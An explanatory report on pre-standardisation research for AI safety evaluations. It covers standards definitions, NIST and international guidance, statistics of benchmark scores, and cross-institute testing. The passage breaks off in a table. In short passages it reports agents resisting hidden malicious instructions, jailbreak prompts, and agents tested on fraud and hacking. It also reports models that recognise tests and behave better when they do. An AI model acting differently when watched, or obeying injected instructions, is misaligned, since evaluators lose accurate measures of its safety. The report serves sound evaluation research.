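# Pre-standardisation research for AI safety: from early science to guidance to formal standards

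## What a standard is and what comes before it

Pre-standardisation research is the scientific and drafting work done before a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out a practice in a formal standard. It includes measurement studies, comparisons between laboratories, work on terminology, and trial guidance. In AI safety, much of this work concerns evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing.

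Automated testing of language models is one such practice. A tester gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software grades the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the software only has to compare each answer with a key. Open-ended tasks need a marking scheme, and the marker is often a second language model. Automated grading makes it practical to test many models in the same way, but the score depends on small decisions about prompt wording, model settings and the choice of grader. Two laboratories that decide differently can report different scores for the same model, which is the main reason for wanting common rules.

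Such rules can appear in five kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | How it changes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Researchers | Peer reviewers, or the institute that publishes it | The authors revise it, or someone publishes a better paper | Nobody |
| Guidance | A public institute, an industry body or a group of institutes | Its publisher | The publisher revises it, often after public comment | Nobody, unless a contract or law takes it up |
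| Technical specification | Experts on a standards committee | The committee | The committee revises it, replaces it or turns it into a full standard | Those who choose to adopt it, unless a contract or law takes it up |
| International standard | Experts on a standards committee | National standards bodies, by vote | The committee drafts a revision and the members vote again | Those who choose to adopt it, unless a contract or law takes it up |
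| Legal requirement | Legislators, regulators or public purchasers | The authority with the power to make the rule | Through legal procedure | Everyone within its scope |

### The documents for automated testing

At the research end, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report in February 2026 on the statistics of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test questions. The institute's researchers fitted generalised linear mixed models, which can treat differences in difficulty between questions as a source of random variation, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this gave a more precise estimate of the uncertainty in a score than current techniques do. Evaluators can choose whether to use the method.

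Guidance is a voluntary document of recommended practices that its publisher can revise without a formal ballot. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, issued draft guidance on automated testing on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. The centre wrote in the NIST announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and it asked commenters which of the listed practices were established and which were still emerging.

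In July a second document followed, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It recommends that they first define what they want to measure, then justify the claim that the chosen benchmark measures it (its construct validity), and check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of AI agents, adversarial attacks on safeguards, or the interpretation of results. This was NAAIMES's first guidance of the kind, according to a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

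A technical specification is a formal but provisional document. ISO publishes one when work on a subject is still developing or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard, and uses it to collect feedback. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a technical specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which adapts an older series on software testing (ISO, 2025). A companion document covers systems that generate text and includes red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the companion document as a working-group draft.

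A full standard for testing language models may come from elsewhere. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi list a project of the engineering association IEEE, P3419, that is meant to set criteria for evaluating them. The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. As the Network points out in a footnote, the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result must reflect what is being tested rather than a quirk of the set-up, it must carry over to real conditions, and another tester must be able to obtain it.

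Several other document types will come up later. A technical report provides information, for instance about the state of the art, and contains no requirements. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need. A working group or an outside organisation agrees on it quickly, and ISO must convert it or withdraw it within six years. An International Workshop Agreement is faster still to produce, because workshop participants approve it outside the usual committees. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

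### The definition of a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO and IEC maintain. The current edition is ISO/IEC (2004), which the two bodies confirmed again in February 2026. Paraphrased, it defines a standard as a document that the parties agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. The document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is intended for common and repeated use, and is meant to achieve the best possible order in a given setting.

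The main requirements in this definition are consensus and approval. A developer's internal testing policy is not a standard, however good it is, because no recognised body has approved it. NIST's guidance is not a standard either, because NIST consults the public but decides on the text alone rather than by consensus.

The definition of a standard no longer requires a basis in mature science. An earlier edition (ISO, 1976) required a standard to rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The current text keeps almost the same words but moves them into a note, which only recommends that standards *should* have such a basis (Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). A committee can therefore produce a document that meets the definition even when there is little science to support it.

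Some scholars use "standard" more broadly, for any rule by an expert body that shapes practice, including the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi reject that usage for their own study because it covers too many different things. The narrow sense is also more useful here, because asking when to standardise only makes sense if a standard differs from the guidance before it.

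### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards fix the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines the basic concepts of AI. In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), NIST was already asking for clearer terms for generative models, fine-tuning and red teaming, and an amendment to the standard was in progress.

Measurement standards specify how to obtain a number or another finding. One example is ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers the use of formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that can prove, for example, that a small change in the input will not change the network's output beyond a set limit.

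Process standards describe how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers the management system through which a company governs its AI activities, but does not set a score that a model must reach.

Performance standards set a required result and leave the means open. A hypothetical one for AI might require a chatbot to refuse 99 per cent of an agreed set of dangerous requests, by whatever technique the developer prefers. But the threshold has no fixed meaning until people agree on which requests to include and what counts as a refusal. This explains the order of work that NIST described, in which testing standards supply the metrics, performance standards build on them, and only then can anyone define an effective safeguard. Where metrics are missing, standardisation relies more on process standards.

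By June 2024, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had published 28 projects and had 33 more in preparation. NIST counted only three of the published projects and four of those in preparation as focused on measurement. None of these seven dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

### Voluntary use and conformity assessment

Organisations usually adopt standards by choice. For some standards, self-interest is enough. A railway that picks its own gauge cannot run its trains on its neighbour's track, so it has a strong reason to conform. But much of the benefit of safety standards goes to other people, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that adoption typically requires pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for reputation. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that uptake of international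 AI standards was otherwise low. One reason the experts gave was that industry groups and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose.

Governments can make a standard mandatory by referring to it in legislation or requiring it in a contract. The standard's text stays the same, and the obligation comes from the law or the contract.

Someone then has to check that a company does what the standard requires, which is called conformity assessment. It has three common forms. In a self-declaration, the company compares its practice with the requirements and states that it meets them. In an audit, an outside examiner inspects records, interviews staff and may issue a certificate. In testing, a laboratory applies a prescribed test to the product.

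The difference matters a good deal for automated evaluations. Without running any questions, an auditor could confirm that a developer had recorded its prompts and checked its automatic grader against human markers, while a laboratory would run the questions again. Like the audit, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a company manages AI, and it contains no measurement of the company's models.

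Certification spreads fastest where a few large buyers demand it of their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because customers in many sectors use the same models and no small group of buyers has as much influence over the developers. Assessing conformity also requires a defined practice to assess against, so NIST expected conformity assessment to become a higher priority only as more of the underlying standards matured.

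### Before, during and after a standard

NIST wrote its 2024 plan under a presidential order on AI, and the plan covers work before, during and after standardisation. Before a standard, researchers run technical studies and pilot experiments to find out what should be standardised. Institutes write guidelines that a standard might build on, and committees agree on informative documents such as technical reports. During standardisation, a committee takes this material, brings in further views and works towards consensus on the rules. Afterwards, users need datasets, benchmarks, reference implementations, verification tools and conformity assessment procedures to help them apply the standard. The April 2025 reissue (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial changes.

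Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, used the same division in a 2026 presentation to the American National Standards Institute. He named three roles for NIST: pre-standardisation research, expert contributions to the drafting of standards, and help with adoption. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* places a pilot project of the same name under the first role. A zero draft is a detailed preliminary text that NIST submits to a standards body through the ordinary channels. To produce one, NIST selects a topic, releases an outline, collects public comments and writes the draft. The project responds to repeated calls for standards on some topics as soon as possible and for a wider range of people to take part in drafting.

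Two other NIST projects from the second half of 2026 are also pre-standardisation work. In July NIST opened a testing programme to which outside groups can submit datasets or models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST supplies common metrics and scoring and withholds the test data so developers cannot train on it. In November NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, which it intends as a basis for later standards and practice guides.

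Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on a different kind of test. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The testing centre CAISI has therefore become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

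The documents on automated testing did not appear in the order that the three periods suggest. ISO and IEC published their technical specification in November 2025, two months before NIST's draft guidance and three months before its statistical report. The Network then built its own guidance on the NIST draft, while an ISO and IEC working group was preparing the specification for text-generating systems. The boundary between preparation and standard is also unclear, since Germany's standards institute lists the published specification as a "pre-standard" in its catalogue (DIN, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, 2025).

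Guidance can also become binding without first becoming a formal standard. US procurement rules require contractors to apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Technical work may also remain after a standard is published. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards for advanced AI will need more detailed technical documents to support them, and that newer, faster institutions should write these documents.

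Standards can come too early or too late, and NIST described the risks of both. If a committee begins before researchers understand the subject well enough, its standard may be ill-founded or even counterproductive. If it finishes too late, the technology may have moved on, or established firms may have built their infrastructure and market power around their own practices. Both risk lock-in, where a practice persists after a better one is available because changing is expensive or many parties would have to change together. Guidelines and technical reports can appear sooner, but they prescribe less and usually rest on less consensus. NIST sorted AI topics into three tiers of readiness by qualitative judgement and called for further thinking on how to assess readiness rigorously.

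## Research: making safety tests repeatable

A standards committee can only prescribe a safety test with confidence if the test works for people other than its designers. To show that it does, researchers first have to define the property they want to measure (the construct), such as how readily a chatbot helps with a crime, and establish that the test measures it (construct validity). The test must also be repeatable, meaning that one laboratory gets nearly the same result each time it runs the test, and reproducible, meaning that different laboratories get nearly the same result with the same method.

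A consistent test can still lack validity. In early 2025 the Network tested the safeguards of two language models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. Another laboratory could have repeated the test and got the same score, but the score partly reflected the models' poor comprehension of Telugu.

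The Network had the same difficulty when it tested AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in their working material better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

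The law can also change what a prompt measures. Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese answers in the ten-language test by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems ended in 2016. A prompt asking for one of his poems therefore no longer tested whether a model respects copyright.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, provides a way to put numbers on consistency. It splits the variation in results into two parts:

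reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose several laboratories score the same model from 0 to 100. Repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The reproducibility variance is 5² + 2² = 29, so the reproducibility standard deviation is about 5.4 points.

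The standard deviation of the difference between two independent results is √2 times that of a single result. If the results follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of such differences are within about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times the standard deviation of a single result. Single results from two laboratories can therefore differ by about 15 points (2.8 × 5.4) through ordinary variation. Two runs in the same laboratory would rarely differ by more than 5.6 points.

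A developer whose model scored 80 in one laboratory and 68 in another could not conclude that the model had changed or that either laboratory had made a mistake. Averaging ten runs in each laboratory would reduce the repeatability variance from 4 to 0.4, but the two averages could still differ by about 14 points. To reduce that difference, the laboratories would have to find out what they were doing differently. Until they did, a pass mark of 75 would mean little, because the same model could pass in one laboratory and fail in the other.

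### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The choice of questions adds another kind of uncertainty. NIST's AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

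On a benchmark of 200 items, a model that solves half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5 has an expected score of 70 per cent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured score, depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

| What the evaluator estimates | One run per item | Ten runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 items | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
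| Accuracy on similar items in general | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |

For the fixed benchmark, the only source of error is that the model may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. The variance of one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. That gives 0.09 for the easy items and 0.25 for the hard ones, or 0.17 on average. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Running each item ten times divides the variance by ten, reducing the standard error to 0.9 points.

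For the wider population of items, the evaluator must also allow for chance in which items were picked. The success probabilities lie 0.2 above or below their mean of 0.7, which adds a variance of 0.04 per item. Rerunning the same items does not reduce this variance, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 1.4 points. Adding new items is more effective than rerunning old ones. With 2,000 answers, the standard error is 1.7 points for 200 items run ten times each and 1.0 point for 2,000 different items run once.

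The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. With one run per item it gives 3.2 points here, which is right for the wider population of items but too large for the fixed benchmark. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety claims usually concern the wider population, not just the 200 dangerous requests in the test. But the calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of that population, and benchmark writers seldom choose their questions at random.

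AI 800-3 also shows that mixed models, when fitted to results from many AI models at once, can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI model. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the estimates showed that chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 AI models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, which suggests either that different questions are hard for people and AI models or that the labels are unreliable.

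*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of AI 800-3, also uses the method to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. In a safety test, the same analysis could distinguish a model that always gives in to certain requests from one that occasionally gives in to any request. The method requires more assumptions, but it offers some ways to check them.

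### Three institutes and one model

These statistics describe results from a single laboratory. Several laboratories must test the same model to show how their results differ, and the Network has organised three such exercises.

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9 per cent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4.

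The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their results differed because they had used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text and had set different limits on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could use for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2. The standard deviation across the three institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9, but the UK and US figures still differed by 1.6 points, more than the uncertainty either had reported. A written protocol could specify the extraction software and the token limit in advance.

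Prompting is harder to standardise. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

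The F1 score combines precision and recall, so both wrong answers and missed ones lower it. The UK and US results differ by 9.4 points, more than twenty times the uncertainty either institute reported, because each error range covered only the variation within that institute's own set-up. The standard deviation across the three results is 4.7 points, close to the 5 in the example above. But three laboratories are too few for a firm estimate, and ISO 5725 assumes that all laboratories follow the same method, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much results can vary when a method is loosely specified.

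Both benchmarks were probably saturated already, meaning good models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to study the process rather than the model. They discussed registering experimental plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also found it more informative to report a range of scores across prompting strategies than a single number.

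### Graders and languages

Singapore led the ten-language exercise and tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Other institutes translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, in slightly different computing environments.

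A third language model graded the answers, as did human annotators at the participating institutes. Their grades differed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0) and Mandarin (10.6). In the most common type of disagreement, the grading model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

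The Japanese results illustrate how far the choice of grader can shift a score. Human annotators rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of hazard prompts. The automatic grader rejected 41 of those 81 and no others. As a result, 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable by the automatic count, compared with 80 per cent by the human count. For the other model, the figures were 97 and 92.5 per cent. Because the error was about twice as large for the first model as for the second, a laboratory could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

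Human grades also have weaknesses. The Japanese annotators could see the automatic grades and the model's name, which may have influenced them. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they reread an answer, and only one person annotated the Telugu results. Vij and colleagues checked repeated runs in only a few languages and reported single runs throughout, so the exercise is better evidence about grading than about repeatability.

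### Agents

The third exercise involved institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. One strand, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the organisers left the automatic grades out of the annotators' sheets.

An agent's record is harder to grade than a chatbot's answer because it includes every step the agent took as well as the final output. UK AISI's results summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two automatic graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. In some cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the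 automatic graders sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

Annotators also disagreed, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. More careful grading cannot resolve such cases until someone defines safe behaviour, so the problem lies in the construct being tested. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) followed up with a joint study of agents that leak data during ordinary use, where there is no attacker and the right behaviour depends heavily on context.

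The UK led the other strand, on hacking. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on tasks from two benchmarks. In each task, an agent has to find hidden text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The three partners agreed on a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with a hierarchical statistical model, related to the method in AI 800-3, and were somewhat surprised that most settings had little effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Switching to either of two alternative prompts or removing a single tool made no significant difference.

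Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was an exception. In the detailed analysis, Model E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. The summary of findings swaps the two models. The settings support the detailed analysis, because only Model F had two extra limits on randomness. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore have treated the two models differently.

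Faults in the computing environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, and more capable models would probably have done so. In one task, the instructions referred to encrypt.txt when the file was actually called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory using the same task would have reproduced the result, and would have noticed the error only by reading the transcripts.

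### The consensus of February 2026

Members of the Network met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 to compare what they had learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* followed in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it
- explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work
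- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and adjust prompts and settings to suit
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money and time are short
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind
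- consider different languages and cultures.

NIST, whose testing centre hosted the meeting, called this consensus "preliminary". None of the eight principles sets a number, such as how many runs are enough or how often an automatic grader may disagree with people. Two laboratories could follow all eight and still report SQuAD2.0 scores nine points apart, as long as both explained their prompts.

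Members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured property could lead to real-world harm. Some outside evaluators use one to keep their tests tied to concrete scenarios, but a score on a public benchmark does not always measure a risk. Members were also undecided about what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited, how much they should publish when details could help someone misuse a model, and how flexible a reporting template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it.

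By July, when the Network issued its first guidance, three institutes had published proposals on these questions. According to AISI, the French institute advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision that a test will inform and to run a light version of the test first. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards. The Singaporean institute covered the testing of whole systems.

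### Elicitation effort

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, more tools, more attempts or a larger token budget. The result of a capability test depends partly on how hard the tester tries to do this. A high score proves that the model can do something, but a low score may only mean that the tester stopped too early. The strength of a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends on how much effort went into eliciting it.

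One possible stopping rule is to raise the budget until the score stops improving. In the hacking tests, the gains levelled off before one million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no further successes. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may behave differently, and a limit fixed for today's models could make later ones look weaker than they are.

How a test defines success matters just as much. On one hacking benchmark, Model F succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others for 57 per cent of the tasks, and Model E did so for 49 per cent. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 20 per cent figure is more relevant to a customer who needs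 the agent to work every time.

Test settings are also hard to standardise when comparing models. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model. A standard that followed this advice would give different models different settings. It would then have to define equal effort across models, which is much harder to write down or audit than a temperature or a token limit. Identical settings are easier to check but can favour the model they suit best.

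### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In the English tasks of the agent exercise, at least two responses from one model and five from the other referred to a simulation. In one case, an agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Clumsy simulated tools explained many of these cases, but not all.

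Seven cases from models that are no longer at the frontier are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is today. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported it in stronger models, which sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. In some of these studies, the models behaved better when they appeared to recognise the test. Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

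A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test will look safer than it is, while an agent that completes a harmful task because it takes the task for fiction may look more dangerous than it is. Repeating the test reveals neither error, because the ISO 5725 calculation detects only errors that differ between runs or between laboratories. If a model recognises the same test everywhere, all the laboratories will get the same wrong result. Standardisation could make this worse, since a fixed and widely used test becomes easier to recognise. More realistic tasks and tools should help, and Seah and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason.

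A related weakness of published tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which opened in July 2026, avoids this by withholding the test data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), participants who supply a dataset receive measurements of how leading models perform on it, and those who submit a model see it listed by name on a public leaderboard, along with the uncertainty of each score.

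The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests over four phases. The first three tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that language tasks are due later, so the programme does not yet cover the kind of safety test the Network has been studying.

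Withholding the data prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Secrecy also conflicts with the Network's call for evaluations that others can repeat. NIST runs every test itself, so differences between laboratories cannot distort its comparisons of models. However, no other laboratory can rerun the tests to see how much its results would differ.

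## Guidance: writing practices down and revising them

Guidance turns scattered experience into a list of recommended practices. The Network's joint tests, for example, showed that answer-extraction software shifts scores and that automatic graders are often too lenient. Without guidance, evaluators who took no part in the tests would have to find the papers and decide which findings apply to their own work. To produce guidance, the publisher gathers such experience, chooses a scope, drafts the practices, takes comments and revises the text.

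The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is an early example, and it does little more than collect practices. The government published it on 27 October 2023, a few days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit. The paper describes nine processes, including model evaluations, security for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Some developers already used some of these processes, and academics and civil society groups had proposed others. The government called the list a snapshot, did not require anyone to follow it, and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable.

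Under one of the nine, responsible capability scaling, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards for each and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also conceded that evaluation science was probably too young to provide tests that reliably detect every risk.

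Many developers have since published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how they identify severe risks and which safeguards those risks require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of the frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
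| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Arrangements for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in evaluations | 7 |

Every framework includes provisions for revising it, but fewer include the elements that depend on measurement, such as thresholds and elicitation. The table records only whether a policy covers a topic, not how well the developer handles it. It also does not show that the UK paper influenced anyone, since a developer had piloted the first framework a month before the paper came out.

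The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the frameworks of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It found an emerging consensus on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. The members had not settled how to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

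### NIST AI 800-2: a draft and its comments

NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, draws on measurement research and on its testing centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. The centre, then called CAISI, chose a type of test that is already common and suits evaluators short of time, expertise or money. It expected to write guidelines for other types later.

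The draft has three groups of practices and a glossary. The first group covers defining an evaluation's objective and selecting benchmarks that serve it. The second covers carrying out the test, from designing the protocol to finding bugs. The third covers analysing results statistically, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims.

CAISI asked which practices are established and which are still emerging. This matters for standardisation because a committee can more safely require a practice that evaluators have tried widely than one that only looks promising. The draft already labels releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging. But a call for comments collects opinions about what is established, so NIST would have to survey evaluators or examine their published reports to find out what they do.

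In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents praised the draft's structure but objected to its focus on capability. They had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They asked NIST to treat reliability as a theme throughout the document and to divide it into four parts:

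- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs
- robustness, or how well it copes with reworded instructions, altered data formats and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause.

Suppose two agents each complete 70 per cent of ten tasks on average. The first always completes the same seven and fails the other three. The second has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt, so its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Over five runs of all ten tasks, the number of tasks completed in every run is seven for the first agent and, on average, fewer than two for the second. A company could avoid giving the first agent the three tasks it fails, but could not predict when the second would fail.

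The Princeton University group therefore wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement of a test protocol, whereas NIST had presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also argued that nobody can check an agent's safety properly without transcripts. They had found in transcripts of customer-service tasks that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. Errors in a benchmark's answer key had also distorted their own reliability measurements by making some agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

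Other commenters looked at how people would use the results. The Box Commons, a little-known group, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address evaluations that support certification and insurance decisions, and to consider readers without technical training. Evaluations used in these ways need to explain more clearly what a score does and does not show, because an insurer may never see the test itself.

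NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. A list of the testing centre's news from late November on NIST's website does not include one, but the list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence.

### The Network's first guidance

NAAIMES built its July 2026 guidance on the NIST draft but narrowed the audience to third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. After choosing a benchmark, these evaluators should:

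1. Design a protocol that fixes the test items, prompts, model settings and scoring.
2. Experiment with prompts and settings to elicit the model's abilities, using different items from those in the final test.
3. Write code in separate modules and number each version, so that anyone can trace a result to the code that produced it.
4. Begin with small trial runs, then run the full test and keep complete logs.
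5. Read transcripts and look for faults, including cheating, unintended refusals and signs that the model has recognised the test.

Different models respond best to different prompts, so the Network had to decide how far evaluators should standardise a test. It says scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model. The prompts and settings for generating outputs should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but evaluators may adapt them to find out what each model can do. They should then record every change and its effect. This makes differences between laboratories easier to explain, though two laboratories with the same aim can still choose different prompts.

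The second step guards against the common mistake of adjusting prompts until the score on certain questions rises, then reporting that score. An evaluator who does this will overestimate how well the model does on new questions. The Network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb.

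Companies that run models for evaluators may compress a model to save computing power or set it up incorrectly, so that it performs worse than the version its developer tested. The Network also recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences. Otherwise, an evaluator might mistake a fault in the service for a weakness in the model.

The Network left several kinds of test out of the guidance.

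| Excluded test | What it examines | Guidance the Network cites instead |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | How well an agent uses tools and carries out long tasks | NIST AI 800-2, a METR protocol and two research papers |
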